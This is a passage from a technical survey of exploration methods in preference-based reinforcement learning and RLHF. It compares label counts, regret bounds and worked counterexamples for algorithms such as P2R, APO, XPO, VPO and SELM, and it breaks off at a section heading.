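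The number of labels does not grow with the number of interactions. P2R requests labels for a new trajectory only if functions that fit all the earlier labels still differ on it, and the eluder dimension limits how often this can happen. For linear rewards, the limit is about d trajectories, however many episodes the algorithm runs. Each of these trajectories takes m comparisons, with m of order dκ²/g², where g is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate. The total is therefore of order d²κ²/g².

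This total depends on g, the size of the errors the algorithm can tolerate. Standard algorithms for small state spaces tolerate errors of order ε/H, which causes no difficulty. Wang and colleagues add that any algorithm can be adapted to tolerate errors of order 1/C, where C is the number of interactions it needs. But with g = 1/C, the label bound becomes d²κ²C², which grows with the number of interactions.

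The m repeated comparisons are hard to carry out with real people. For d = 20, rewards that differ by at most 1 and g = 0.1, a single pair of trajectories needs about 207,000 comparisons, before constants and logarithms. The analysis treats the answers as independent, but a person who sees the same pair twice will probably remember the first answer. Wang and colleagues raise the same doubt about a variant in which one person ranks several copies of the same two items. The fixed reference adds to the difficulty, because a comparison between a good trajectory and a random policy's is usually lopsided.

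P2R also relies on people being inconsistent. Suppose one policy always earns 1, while another earns x with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Perfectly consistent labelers would rank x above 1 and 1 above 0 whether x is 2 or 4, but the second policy is better only if x is 4. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify from perfectly consistent labels.

They also give P-OMLE, a version of the optimistic algorithm OMLE that fits the reward directly to the labels. For trajectory rewards, P2R's label bound with OMLE grows with the cube of the reward's eluder dimension, and P-OMLE reduces this to the first power, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of reward functions. But P-OMLE requests a label in every round, so its label count again depends on how hard the transitions are to learn.

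### Designing the questions batch by batch

A learner can also alternate between exploring and asking for labels. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' LRPO-OD adds a D-optimal design to RPO, their randomised algorithm. The learner explores as in RPO, except that it keeps the same comparison policy throughout a batch and stores each pair of trajectories without a label. Once labelling all the stored pairs would multiply the determinant of V by a set factor, say 2, the learner stops exploring and selects pairs to label. It repeatedly picks the stored pair that raises the determinant most, until the determinant reaches the value that labelling every stored pair once would have given. People can label the chosen pairs in parallel.

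The determinant can double only about d log T times, which limits the number of batches. With d = 10, a million rounds and features scaled to length 1, there are at most about 170 batches, averaging at least about 6,000 rounds each. Regret remains of the same order as RPO's. The theorem does not guarantee fewer labels, and no such guarantee could hold for every problem, because regret of order √T requires on the order of T labels in the worst case. In ten runs of a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with labels computed from the true reward instead of given by people, LRPO-OD achieved the highest reward of the three versions tested and used far fewer labels.

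Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also analyse a pure-exploration variant, which centres the random reward on zero instead of the current estimate. After T labels, the output policy is within order √(κd³/T) of the best. The policies used to collect trajectories do not depend on the labels, so a learner could collect all its trajectories first, as REGIME does. It would solve an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in place of REGIME's intractable search. Getting within ε of the best policy takes order κd³/ε² labels, which is fewer than REGIME needs if κ exceeds d. This condition does not appear in the paper's own comparison because the comparison uses REGIME's trajectory count, which is larger than its label count.

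### Pairs whose order is already clear

G- and D-optimal designs depend only on how wide the margin of error is. Suppose the reward difference is between 0.5 and 2.5 for one pair and between −0.1 and 0.2 for another. The first interval is much wider, but the first pair already has a clear winner, while the order of the second is still uncertain. For a similar reason, AURORA stops requesting labels once only one candidate is left.

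Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, build a design around this observation. Their learner has a fixed pool of pairs and must correctly predict the preferred answer in every pair. The design divides each pair's uncertainty by the size of its reward difference and minimises the largest of these ratios. The square of the best attainable ratio, written ρ*, measures how hard the pool is, and the leading term of the label bound is ρ* times logarithmic factors. The paper's lower bound shows that this term cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors and a factor of about κ/8.

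The benefit is clearest when the pairs differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose there are d pairs with unrelated features, and the reward difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is ε. A learner that always queries the pair with the widest margin of error measures all the pairs equally well, so its label bound is of order d/ε². Zhao and Jun's simpler greedy rule subtracts the estimated reward difference from the margin of error and queries the pair with the largest result. It needs only order d + 1/ε² labels. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

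The full label bound also has terms that stay large even if every pair is easy. The algorithm begins by collecting labels chosen by a G-optimal design. For ten features, 1,000 pairs and a 5% chance of failure, this step requires more than three million labels. At the end, the learner repeats all the questions from its main phase, because the confidence bound does not hold for questions chosen in response to earlier answers. The greedy rule avoids these steps, but Zhao and Jun prove its label count only for the example above.

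Ranking every pair correctly is also a stricter goal than finding a good policy, because the learner has to collect labels even for near-ties, where choosing the worse option barely lowers the reward. The order of the second- and third-best answers matters for an accurate reward model that will serve many purposes, but not for a policy that always gives the best answer.

### Choosing the prompts too

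APPO and AURORA accept whatever prompts they are given. A developer who pays people to label data can also choose the prompts, and *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Mehta, Neopane and colleagues, 2023) introduced a theoretical setting for this choice. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) later presented an algorithm called AE-Borda. It estimates each answer's Borda score, the probability that the answer beats one drawn uniformly at random. For each prompt, AE-Borda subtracts the highest lower limit on any answer's score from the highest upper limit, and it chooses the prompt with the largest difference.

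For example, suppose one answer to a prompt has a score between 0.8 and 0.9, and another has a score between 0.1 and 0.6. The second score is very uncertain, but the second answer cannot be the best, so the gap is only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. If another prompt has answers with scores between 0.4 and 0.7 and between 0.3 and 0.6, its gap is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the learner asks about that prompt instead. It shows the answer with the highest upper limit beside a random one. For linear scores, after T labels the final policy's shortfall is of order d/√T, even on the prompt where it does worst.

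Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, object to AE-Borda's random second answer, which makes labels less informative, as it does in APPO. They also point out that AE-Borda assumes the Borda score is as simple a function of the features as the reward, which is generally false under the Bradley-Terry model. Their algorithm, APO, searches all prompts and pairs of answers for the most uncertain reward difference. It weights past comparisons by the slope of the preference curve, and its worst-prompt shortfall is of order d√(κ/T). For single answers, this corresponds to κd²/ε² labels, a factor of κ fewer than REGIME's bound. But the weights depend on the current reward estimate, so APO needs labels as it goes along.

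Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts uniformly at random can fail. Their example has N prompts with two answers each. The feature difference between the better and the worse answer is (1, 0) for all prompts except one, where it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true reward vector is α · (1/2, √3/2), so the better answer's reward is higher by α/2 on every prompt. If the number of labels is much smaller than N, the learner will probably never draw the exceptional prompt. If it doesn't, and all its labels favour the better answer, the maximum-likelihood estimate among vectors of length at most α is (α, 0). This estimate ranks the answers correctly on all the ordinary prompts, but on the exceptional one it gives the worse answer a reward that is higher by α/2.

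With N = 10,000, 100 labels and the value of α used in the proof, the failure occurs with probability at least 98%, and the learner loses 9.2 on the exceptional prompt. But the loss averaged over all prompts is about 0.0009, so the example matters mainly to developers who care about rare prompts, such as unusual medical questions, rather than average quality. The example also requires α to grow with N, since otherwise some labels would favour the worse answer.

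APO would select the exceptional prompt by its second label, because a first label on an ordinary prompt would leave the exceptional prompt's direction the most uncertain. But its theorem does not guarantee success here, because κ is about 100 million. Even ignoring constants, the bound on APO's shortfall stays above 9.2 until the learner has more than four million labels. In this example, the case for choosing prompts actively rests on how APO selects them, and its proven rate adds little support.

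### The cost of poor behaviour while exploring

Collecting trajectories first suits a developer who gets labels in large batches and loses nothing when the learner behaves badly. A robot in a simulator can fall over repeatedly without harm, and showing a bad answer to a paid labeller costs only the price of the label. Zhan and colleagues note that interactive methods are slow because people have to wait while the learner gathers new trajectories. REGIME removes this wait because many people can provide all its labels at the same time. It is less suited to a chatbot that explores on its users or a robot in a real kitchen, because it may run terrible policies for as long as they are informative.

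Some of REGIME's labels will also be wasted. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies systems that use labels during training. It finds that questions about behaviour far from the current policy do little to improve that policy, and it recommends asking about recent behaviour instead. REGIME cannot follow this advice because it has to prepare for every possible reward, so its queries cover directions that a few early labels might have shown to be irrelevant.

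We can estimate how much this approach adds to regret if the learner uses its final policy for the rest of a run of T rounds. To find a policy within T^(−a) of the best, it needs on the order of T^(2a) labels and about as many rounds of exploration, with the other quantities fixed. Each exploratory round may lose a constant amount, so exploration may lose order T^(2a) in total, and the remaining rounds lose T^(1−a). Up to a = 1/3, the loss after exploration is at least as large as the loss during it, so the learner matches the best possible exponents for labels and regret. For larger a, the loss during exploration is greater. This approach therefore cannot reduce regret below order T^(2/3), whereas Wu and Sun's PR-LSVI reaches order √T by improving its policy while it explores.

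## Adding an exploration bonus to language-model training: the XPO algorithm

The algorithms described so far explore by measuring uncertainty, either with a matrix of feature differences or with a set of reward functions that still fit the labels. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* that such measures are extremely difficult to construct for neural networks, especially large language models. Exploratory preference optimization (XPO) avoids them by adding a term to DPO's training loss that makes the model optimistic about answers it has not tried. Xie and colleagues released XPO as a preprint in May 2024, and two other groups published very similar methods within the same week. Xie and colleagues presented XPO at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

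### DPO and its online form

The best policy under the KL-penalised objective determines the reward difference between any two answers to a prompt. DPO uses this fact to train a language model as if it were a reward model. Every policy π has an implied reward,

r_π(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

which is high for answers that π gives more often than the reference policy does. For a labelled pair with preferred answer y₊ and rejected answer y₋, the DPO loss is

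−log σ(r_π(x, y₊) − r_π(x, y₋)).

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the observed label, given the implied rewards. Minimising its sum over all pairs is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation, as in fitting an ordinary reward model, but it produces a policy directly.

When β is small, the policy has to change a lot to represent even a modest preference. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of one answer and halving that of another implies a reward difference of only 0.14. A difference of 1 requires changing the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of about 22,000.

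Guo and colleagues proposed an online form of DPO in 2024. In each round, the learner fits a policy to all the labelled pairs so far, draws two answers to a new prompt from that policy, and gets a label for the pair. Iterative DPO works the same way but draws a large batch of pairs between updates. Xie and colleagues call both methods passive exploration, because a new kind of answer can enter the data only through the randomness of sampling.

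### When online DPO never sees the better answer

Xie and colleagues prove that passive exploration can fail for a very long time. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a problem with two answers in which, with probability at least 1/4, every policy that online DPO produces stays at least 1/8 below the optimum for

½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds.

That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 259 at β = 0.02, but only 6 at β = 0.05.

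The better answer has reward 1, the worse has reward 1/2, and the reference policy gives the better one with probability exp(−1/(8β)). At β = 0.01, this is about 1 in 268,000. The learner chooses between the reference policy and the optimal one. It starts with the reference policy, so both answers in the first pair are almost certainly the worse one. Comparing an answer with itself gives a DPO loss of log 2 under every policy, so the two policies tie. In the proof, the tie goes to the reference policy, and the next round starts from the same position.

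The tie-breaking rule matters because a learner that broke the tie the other way would find the optimal policy immediately. But the rule is natural for gradient-based training that starts from the reference policy, since a loss that does not depend on the policy has zero gradient and leaves the policy unchanged. At β = 0.01, the KL-penalised value is 0.875 for the optimal policy and 0.5 for the reference policy, so the actual shortfall is 3/8.

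This example is constructed as a worst case. If the reference policy gave the better answer 1% of the time, online DPO would see it after about 50 rounds on average. The result is relevant to answers that a model would almost never produce on its own, such as the novel and correct proofs that Xie and colleagues have in mind. Offline and iterative DPO fail on the same example because their data also come from the reference policy.

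A second construction shows that online DPO can fail with any reference policy. There are K answers, and the one that the reference policy gives least often has reward 1, while the others have reward 0. If K is at most exp(1/(8β)), online DPO can stay 1/8 below the optimum for K/2 rounds, which is 500 rounds with 1,000 answers and β = 0.018. The learner again has only two policies to choose from, so it could have learned which is better within a few labels by trying the second one.

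### One round of XPO

XPO starts from the reference policy and repeats the following steps.

1. The learner receives a prompt. It draws the first answer y from its current policy and the second answer ỹ from the reference policy.
2. A person compares the two, and the learner adds the labelled pair to its data.
3. The new policy is the one that minimises the DPO loss over all pairs plus α · Σ log π(ỹ|x), where the sum runs over all the reference answers so far and α > 0 sets the strength of the bonus.

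After T rounds, the learner outputs whichever of its policies performs best on separate validation data. With α = 0, the method is the same as online DPO except for where the second answer comes from.

In the failure example at β = 0.01, the first pair again consists of the worse answer twice, so the DPO loss is again log 2 for both policies. The optimal policy gives the worse answer with probability e^(−37.5), so the added term is −37.5α for that policy and almost zero for the reference policy. XPO therefore switches to the optimal policy after one round, however small α is.

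Suppose instead that the two answers are equally good, so the reference policy is the right choice. XPO still switches to the other policy and compares the two answers. Each comparison raises the other policy's DPO loss by 0.031 more, on average, than the reference policy's. Once the accumulated difference outweighs the bonus, XPO returns to the reference policy. But the bonus grows by 37.5α every round, so XPO occasionally tries the other policy again. In the long run, it compares the two answers in a fraction of about 1,200α of the rounds, which is 1.2% for α = 0.00001. The theorem below sets α in proportion to 1/√T, so this exploration takes on the order of √T rounds in total.

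This correction works only if the second answer comes from a source other than the current policy. If both answers came from a policy that almost always gives the same answer, the learner would keep comparing that answer with itself. Xie and colleagues state that drawing both answers from the current policy can stop the learner from exploring properly when β is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage. Their general version of XPO can draw the second answer from any fixed policy or from one of the learner's earlier policies, chosen at random.

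### How the added term produces optimism

It is not obvious that lowering the probability of the reference policy's answers amounts to optimism about reward. The link is the identity behind DPO. In terms of the best attainable value, V⋆(x) = β log Z(x), it is

V⋆(x) = r(x, y) − β log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

for every answer y.

Any other policy π is optimal for some other reward function. We can ask what the best attainable value would be if that reward function were true. Because labels never reveal the absolute level of reward, some anchor is needed, and the natural one is to let the reference policy's answers keep their true average reward. Averaging the identity over those answers gives an implied value of

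(average reward of the reference policy) + β · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The first part is the same for every π, and the second grows as π gives less probability to answers that the reference policy often gives. Apart from a constant, −Σ log π(ỹ|x) estimates this divergence multiplied by the number of rounds. Therefore, among policies that fit the labels about equally well, minimising the XPO loss favours the one with the highest implied value.

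The bonus is compatible with the penalty in the objective, even though the bonus rewards distance from the reference policy and the penalty discourages it. The two divergences run in opposite directions, and the two terms have different roles. The penalty β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) is part of the learner's objective and also enters the implied value. The bonus affects only which reward function the learner should believe while the labels are consistent with more than one.

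The added term does not identify which untried answers are promising. If the policy class were unrestricted, the learner could move the freed probability to any unlabelled answer with the same effect on the loss. Which answers the learner explores therefore has to depend on the limits of the policy class, and this dependence also appears in the theorem.

### The guarantee

Theorem 3.1 of Xie and colleagues assumes the Bradley-Terry model and total rewards between 0 and R. It makes three further assumptions:

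- The policy class Π contains the optimal policy π⋆.
- For every policy in Π and every answer, the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) lies between −V_max/β and V_max/β.
- Transitions are deterministic, although the learner need not know them.

With a suitable α, the final policy's shortfall on the KL-penalised objective is, with probability 1 − δ, at most of order

(V_max + R) · e^(2R) · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T).

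Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and C_cov measures how hard the class is to explore. Getting within ε of the best policy takes on the order of C_cov · log|Π|/ε² rounds, times the square of the factors in front of the root. No factor grows exponentially with 1/β, unlike the number of rounds online DPO needs in the failure example. V_max can stay near R as β shrinks, so a developer can choose a very small β and get a guarantee on plain reward.

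Text generation satisfies the third assumption, but most robot tasks do not, because chance affects the next state. Two trajectories with the same actions can then earn different rewards, and the policy's probabilities of choosing those actions may not reflect the difference. When that happens, the identity fails for individual trajectories, and Xie and colleagues doubt that the DPO loss suits such tasks without further changes. PR-LSVI can handle these tasks, but only with linear features.

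The factor e^(2R) is about 7 at R = 1 and 22,000 at R = 5. The number of rounds scales with the square of this factor, which is about 55 at R = 1 and 485 million at R = 5. Xie and colleagues call exponential dependence on the reward range an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model, but *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* later claimed a bound without it.

The size of the policy class also makes it hard to apply the theorem literally. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 128 billion settings, so log|Π| is about 89 billion. This count is surely too pessimistic, because it treats every setting as a separate policy, and the XPO paper uses finite classes only to simplify the presentation. Still, the theorem does not give a realistic number of labels for such a model.

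### Coverage and coverability

C_cov is the coverability coefficient. For a single prompt, it is

C_cov = min over μ of the largest value of π(y)/μ(y),

where the largest value is over all answers y and all policies π in the class. The distribution μ can be any distribution over answers, and the learner does not need to know it. If C_cov is 10, then some distribution gives every answer at least a tenth of the probability that any policy in the class gives it.

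The best μ gives each answer a probability proportional to the highest probability that any policy gives it. C_cov is therefore the sum of these highest probabilities over all answers. It cannot exceed the number of answers or the number of policies, and it is much smaller when the policies put most of their probability on the same answers.

Coverage by the reference policy uses the same ratio but fixes μ = π_ref. Earlier bounds for offline RLHF, and for online methods that explore passively, depend on this kind of coverage. In the failure example, the reference policy almost always gives the worse answer and the optimal policy almost always gives the better one, so C_cov is just under 2, but the largest ratio to the reference policy is about 268,000 at β = 0.01. A learner needs a number of rounds comparable to that ratio if it waits for the reference policy to produce the better answer,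 but not if it deliberately tries both policies.

Coverability is never larger than reference coverage, but it can still be large. If a class contains 1,000 policies, each of which always gives one answer that no other policy gives, C_cov is 1,000. If the class contains every possible policy, C_cov is the number of possible answers, which is about 10⁴⁷ even for ten-token answers. A large neural network can probably learn to give almost any answer with high probability, so its C_cov may also be enormous.

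The coefficient C_cov doesn't account for similarity between answers. A more general version of the theorem uses this similarity by replacing C_cov with a measure, much like the eluder dimension, of how often a policy that fits the past comparisons can still be wrong about new ones. Under the usual linear assumptions, with d features and H steps, the final shortfall is of order R · e^(2R) · d√(H/T), regardless of the number of answers.

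### The proof in three steps

The first step splits the shortfall of a policy π into two parts. Let e(y) = r_π(x, y) − r(x, y) be the error in its implied reward. Then

J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π) = β · E[log π(ỹ|x) − log π⋆(ỹ|x)] + E[e(y) − e(ỹ)],

where y comes from π and ỹ from the reference policy. The first part is negative if the policy's implied value is above the true one, so an optimistic policy can have a large shortfall only if the second part is large. The second part is the error in the reward difference between the policy's own answer and a reference answer. XPO collects labels on exactly such pairs.

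Those labels come from earlier policies, but the current policy may give different answers. The second step uses coverability to relate errors on the current policy's answers to errors on the earlier ones. An answer counts as new until the earlier policies have together given it about C_cov times as much probability as μ does. Errors on new answers add up to at most a multiple of C_cov over the whole run. For the remaining answers, the squared errors on past pairs bound the error under the current policy, with a factor of C_cov · log T.

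These two steps leave the optimism term plus a weighted sum of squared errors on past pairs. The optimal policy would make this total zero. The third step shows that the XPO loss estimates the total, so the total at the loss's minimiser cannot be far above zero. The loss measures errors in predicted preferences, and converting them into errors in reward introduces the factor e^(2R). The best α then balances the regret from exploration against the error in the fit and gives the √(1/T) rate.

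The proof bounds the average shortfall over all rounds before bounding the final policy's shortfall, so it also gives regret of order √T if regret counts only the first answer in each round. The second answer comes from the reference policy, whose shortfall never changes, so regret over both answers grows in proportion to T unless the reference policy is already optimal.

### What a developer would have to compute

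The theorem assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of its loss in every round. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in features up to normalisation, the DPO loss is convex, so gradient descent can find the minimum. Adding the optimism term destroys this convexity. Xie and colleagues note that the loss becomes convex again when β is at least of the order of R, and they expect the problem to become harder as β approaches zero, which is also where the bonus is most useful. In that limit, with a suitable α, the loss approaches a standard form of optimism that is computationally intractable in general.

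Unlike earlier general methods such as PbOP, XPO has a differentiable loss, and a developer can add its extra term to existing DPO code in one line. The theoretical value of α depends on C_cov, R and V_max, but nobody can compute C_cov for a language model, so developers have to tune α.

Retraining a language model after every label would also be impractical. An extension in the paper's appendix draws K pairs from each policy before updating. The number of updates then only has to be of order V_max · C_cov/ε, up to logarithmic factors, while the total number of labels stays of order 1/ε². For a class with small C_cov, a few dozen large batches might be enough.

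### VPO and SELM

Cen and colleagues derive almost the same loss by starting from a reward function. Their method, value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), fits the reward by minimizing the negative log-likelihood of the labels minus α times the best value attainable under that reward. The labels don't determine the absolute level of reward, so VPO requires the average reward of a fixed "calibration" policy to be zero. The best value then equals −β times the average of log(π/π_ref) over that policy's answers. The result is the DPO loss plus a term that lowers the probability of the calibration policy's answers. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, this term has the same form as XPO's. Reversing the term's sign gives a pessimistic method for offline data that keeps the model close to the calibration policy.

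VPO draws both answers from the current policy. Its regret bound therefore covers both answers, unlike XPO's. The theorem assumes linear rewards with d features of length at most 1 and a reward vector of length at most B. When the calibration policy is the reference policy, regret on the KL-penalised objective is of order

e^(2B + B/β) · √(dT).

The bound grows exponentially in 1/β, so it is informative only for fairly large β. With B = 1 and β = 1, the factor is 20. With β = 0.1 it is about 163,000, and the bound on the average shortfall does not fall to 1 until T reaches about 26 billion times d. The exponential factor may not be just an artefact of the proof, given what Xie and colleagues say about drawing both answers from the current policy.

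Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, add the same kind of term in their SELM method. They measure optimism by how far the best answers might exceed those of the reference policy. They also observe that DPO without a bonus already lowers the average log-probability of the reference policy's answers, and so drifts towards unseen answers regardless of quality. In their analysis, the new term mainly lowers the probability of answers with a low implied reward.

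SELM has a theoretical and a practical version. The theoretical version compares an answer from the current policy with one from the reference policy, as XPO does. The practical version starts from an existing preference dataset. For each prompt, the current model writes a new answer, a ranking model ranks it alongside the two answers in the dataset, and the best and worst of the three become the training pair. After each iteration, the newly trained model becomes the reference policy. Xiong and colleagues say of a similar method that resetting the reference in this way in effect optimises reward alone, because many small changes can add up to a large departure from the original model.

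The first version of the SELM paper had no regret bound. The second adds one of order

√(D · e^(2M) · T · log|Π|),

where D is a complexity measure of order d for log-linear policies, and M is the largest absolute value of log(π/π_ref). The proof follows that of Xie and colleagues, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. But M corresponds to V_max/β in XPO's assumptions, so the bound is again exponential in 1/β. In the failure example at β = 0.01, M is 37.5 and e^M is about 2 × 10¹⁶, whereas XPO's e^(2R) is about 7. The last step of the proof in fact gives e^(4M) under the root, not e^(2M), which makes the difference larger. The theoretical algorithm also resets the reference policy after every round, while the proof treats that policy as fixed.

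| Method | Second answer | Setting of the guarantee | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Reference policy | General policy class, deterministic transitions | e^(2R) |
| VPO | Current policy | Linear rewards, single-step answers | e^(2B + B/β) |
| SELM, theoretical version | Reference policy | General policy class, single-step answers | e^M, with M of order 1/β |

### Exploring through the second answer instead

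The earlier iterative method of Xiong and colleagues explores through its choice of a second policy, without changing the training loss. The main policy is optimal for the reward estimated by maximum likelihood, with no bonus. The second policy, called the "enhancer", supplies the other answer. If the offline data already cover the optimal policy well, the enhancer can be the reference policy. Otherwise, the learner looks for the policy whose average features differ from the main policy's in the most uncertain direction.

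Xie and colleagues group this work with methods that explore passively and need good coverage from the reference policy. That description fits the first option but not the second, which explicitly seeks out uncertainty. The second option requires known features and a search over policies, for much the same reason REGIME does. XPO replaces both requirements with a single loss that can be computed for any language model, but no known method is guaranteed to minimise it.

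## When an exploring learner compares the wrong answers: three-answer counterexamples

XPO, VPO and SELM add nearly the same optimism term to the training loss. The term steers the learner towards untried answers, but how much a label reveals about an untried answer depends on which answer it is compared with. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) constructs two problems, each with three answers and no prompt, in which the learner keeps comparing the wrong answers. VPO fails on one because it draws both answers from its current policy. XPO and the theoretical version of SELM fail on the other because they draw one answer from the reference policy.

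### VPO keeps comparing two poor answers

In the problem where VPO fails, one answer has reward 1 and two poor answers have reward 0. The reference policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time. The learner knows only that rewards lie between 0 and R. VPO measures optimism against a calibration policy, which here gives the good answer more than half the time and splits the rest equally between the two poor answers.

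Suppose both answers in the first round are poor, which happens with probability 4/9. The label gives no information about the good answer, so the optimism term alone determines its estimated reward. This term favours reward estimates under which some policy beats the calibration policy by a wide margin. If the calibration policy gives the good answer 80% of the time, another policy can beat it by at most 0.2R when that answer is rated highest, but by up to 0.8R when it is rated lowest. VPO therefore sets the good answer's estimated reward to 0 and that of at least one poor answer to R. The next policy then gives the good answer with probability at most 1/(2 + e^(R/β)). The next pair will almost certainly be two poor answers again, and its label cannot correct the mistake.

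Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, VPO stays at least 1/2 below the optimum from round 2 until round e^(R/β)/2. This holds for any bonus strength, provided R/β is at least 3. With R = 1, the failure lasts about 11,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 243 million at β = 0.05.

Calibrating against the uniform reference policy does not remove the trap. With probability 2/9, the first pair contains both poor answers, and one of them wins. An estimate of R for the winner and 0 for the other two answers then maximises both the fit to the label and the optimism term. From then on, the learner almost always compares the winner with itself. Xie and colleagues had warned of this kind of failure.

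Cen and colleagues' regret bound for VPO grows exponentially in 1/β, and a better proof could not remove this dependence. If a learner loses 1/2 per round for e^(R/β)/2 rounds, then any regret bound of the form C√T that holds for it must have C at least about a third of e^(R/(2β)).

### XPO compares good answers with a hopeless one

A natural fix is to draw one answer from the current policy and the other from the calibration policy, because the optimism term concerns the difference between the two. XPO does this with the reference policy as the calibration policy, and it avoids the failure above because the reference policy gives the good answer a third of the time.

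Li and Yan's other problem has a poor answer with reward 0, a runner-up with reward R − 2 and a best answer with reward R. The reference policy gives the best answer and the runner-up with probability q each, and otherwise gives the poor answer. (Li and Yan write κ for 1/q, which is unrelated to the slope of the preference curve.)

Let R = 10 and q = 1/11,000. There is a 14% chance that the reference policy supplies only the poor answer for 11,000 rounds. The best answer beats the poor one in 99.995% of comparisons, and the runner-up beats it in 99.97%. As long as neither has lost, the labels and the optimism term both push their estimated rewards up to the maximum, R. The learner then gives the two answers equally often, so about half the time its reward is 2 below the best answer's. While every reference answer is the poor one, the learner does not compare the best answer directly with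 the runner-up. If it did, the best answer would win 88% of the time, and a majority of nine such labels would identify it with probability 99.8%.

The formal result assumes β ≤ 1 and 1/q ≤ e^(R/β). With probability at least 1/64, the learner stays at least 0.01 below the optimum until round 1/q or round e^R/2, whichever comes first. The 0.01 is cautious, since the shortfall is about 0.93 in the example above with β = 0.1. The 1/64 needs a correction because the proof uses R − 1 for the runner-up's reward, while the example uses R − 2. The correction changes the constant, but the failure still lasts exponentially long.

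This lower bound is consistent with XPO's theorem. With three answers, the coverability coefficient is at most 3, and the theorem's bound on the shortfall is of order e^(2R)/√T, times smaller factors. That bound cannot fall below 1 until T reaches e^(4R), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ at R = 10, whereas the failure is proven for only the first 11,000 rounds. The example also doesn't contradict the claim that XPO avoids factors exponential in 1/β, because the failure is proven for at most (e^R)/2 rounds, however small β is. It does limit how far anyone could improve the theorem, because any bound for XPO that shrinks with 1/√T needs a factor of at least order e^(R/2).

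### Comparing each policy with its predecessor

Li and Yan replace the fixed calibration policy with the learner's current policy. In round t, their algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. The learner draws one answer from its previous policy π_{t−1} and one from its current policy π_t, and asks for a label.
2. It chooses the reward function that maximises the log-likelihood of all labels plus α_t times the largest advantage that any policy could have over π_t, after subtracting the KL penalty.
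3. The next policy, π_{t+1}, is the optimal policy for that reward function.

Round t + 1 then compares answers from π_t and π_{t+1}, so the label gives information about the same difference that the optimism term inflated. PR-LSVI also compares against the previous policy, but it explores by adding noise.

On the problem where VPO fails, a learner that has given only poor answers now measures optimism relative to those answers. The good answer has the largest possible estimated advantage over them, because no label has yet limited its estimated reward. The next policy therefore favours the good answer, which beats a poor one in 73% of comparisons. On the problem where XPO fails, successive policies soon give mostly the best answer and the runner-up, so many pairs contain one of each.

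### A regret rate that depends on the penalty

The guarantee covers a finite number of answers, A, and regret on the KL-penalised objective. Let q now be a number such that, for any two answers, the reference policy gives the better one at least q times as often as the worse one. With a suitable α_t, regret is at most of order

(1/q)^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

multiplied by a polynomial in A, R and log T. A more general version of the assumption exempts pairs with similar rewards and adds a term to the bound.

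| β | Power of T | Value at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.505 | 1,070 |
| 0.1 | 0.524 | 1,390 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 10,000 |

Li and Yan note that InstructGPT worked best with β around 0.01 to 0.02, where the rate is close to √T. An exponent that depends on β makes sense only because the Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale of the reward. With reward in other units, the same penalty would have a different β.

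To see why β affects the rate, consider a pair in which one answer is much worse. Labels on this pair reveal little about the size of the gap, so the learner's estimate may be far off, but the error costs nothing unless the pair comes up. After N comparisons, the learner's estimate of the worse answer's chance of winning is at most of order αR/N, if the true chance is smaller still. For a large gap g, that chance is about e^(−g). The KL-penalised policy gives the worse answer at most e^(−g/β)/q times as often as the better one, and therefore at most about (αR/N)^(1/β)/q times as often. Over T rounds, N cannot exceed order T · (αR/N)^(1/β)/q. Solving for N gives

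N ≤ (T/q)^(β/(β+1)) · (αR)^(1/(β+1)),

up to constants. A heavier penalty therefore keeps the worse answer in play for longer. A smaller α reduces this number, but another part of the regret is of order T/α. Both parts are of the same order when α is about T^(1/(β+2)), which gives the stated rate.

The factor (1/q)^β is small in the two-answer example on which online DPO failed. The reference policy in that example gives the better answer with probability q = exp(−1/(8β)), so the factor is e^(1/8), or about 1.13, for every β.

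The polynomial factors are less mild, since the proof ends with a factor of A³R² · log²T. With ten answers, R = 5 and β = 0.1, the bound exceeds R per round until T passes about 10¹⁴, even without its constants and the factor for q. As with AURORA, A is extremely large for a language model. The theorem also does not cover prompts, an extension Li and Yan leave to future work.

They also conjecture that, for β > 0, any algorithm that avoids exponential factors must have regret that grows faster than √T, with an exponent that depends on β. They leave open whether their own rate is optimal. They argue that a larger β slows learning by putting more weight on staying close to the reference policy. The penalty alone cannot explain such a slowdown, because Zhao and colleagues proved regret of order log T under the same kind of penalty when the learner observes rewards directly. If the conjecture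 is true, the cause must be the information missing from comparisons. In practice, removing the exponential factor would more than make up for the faster growth. With R = 5 and β = 1, e^(2R) · √T exceeds T^(2/3) until T reaches about 10²⁶.

### Where the exponential factor comes from

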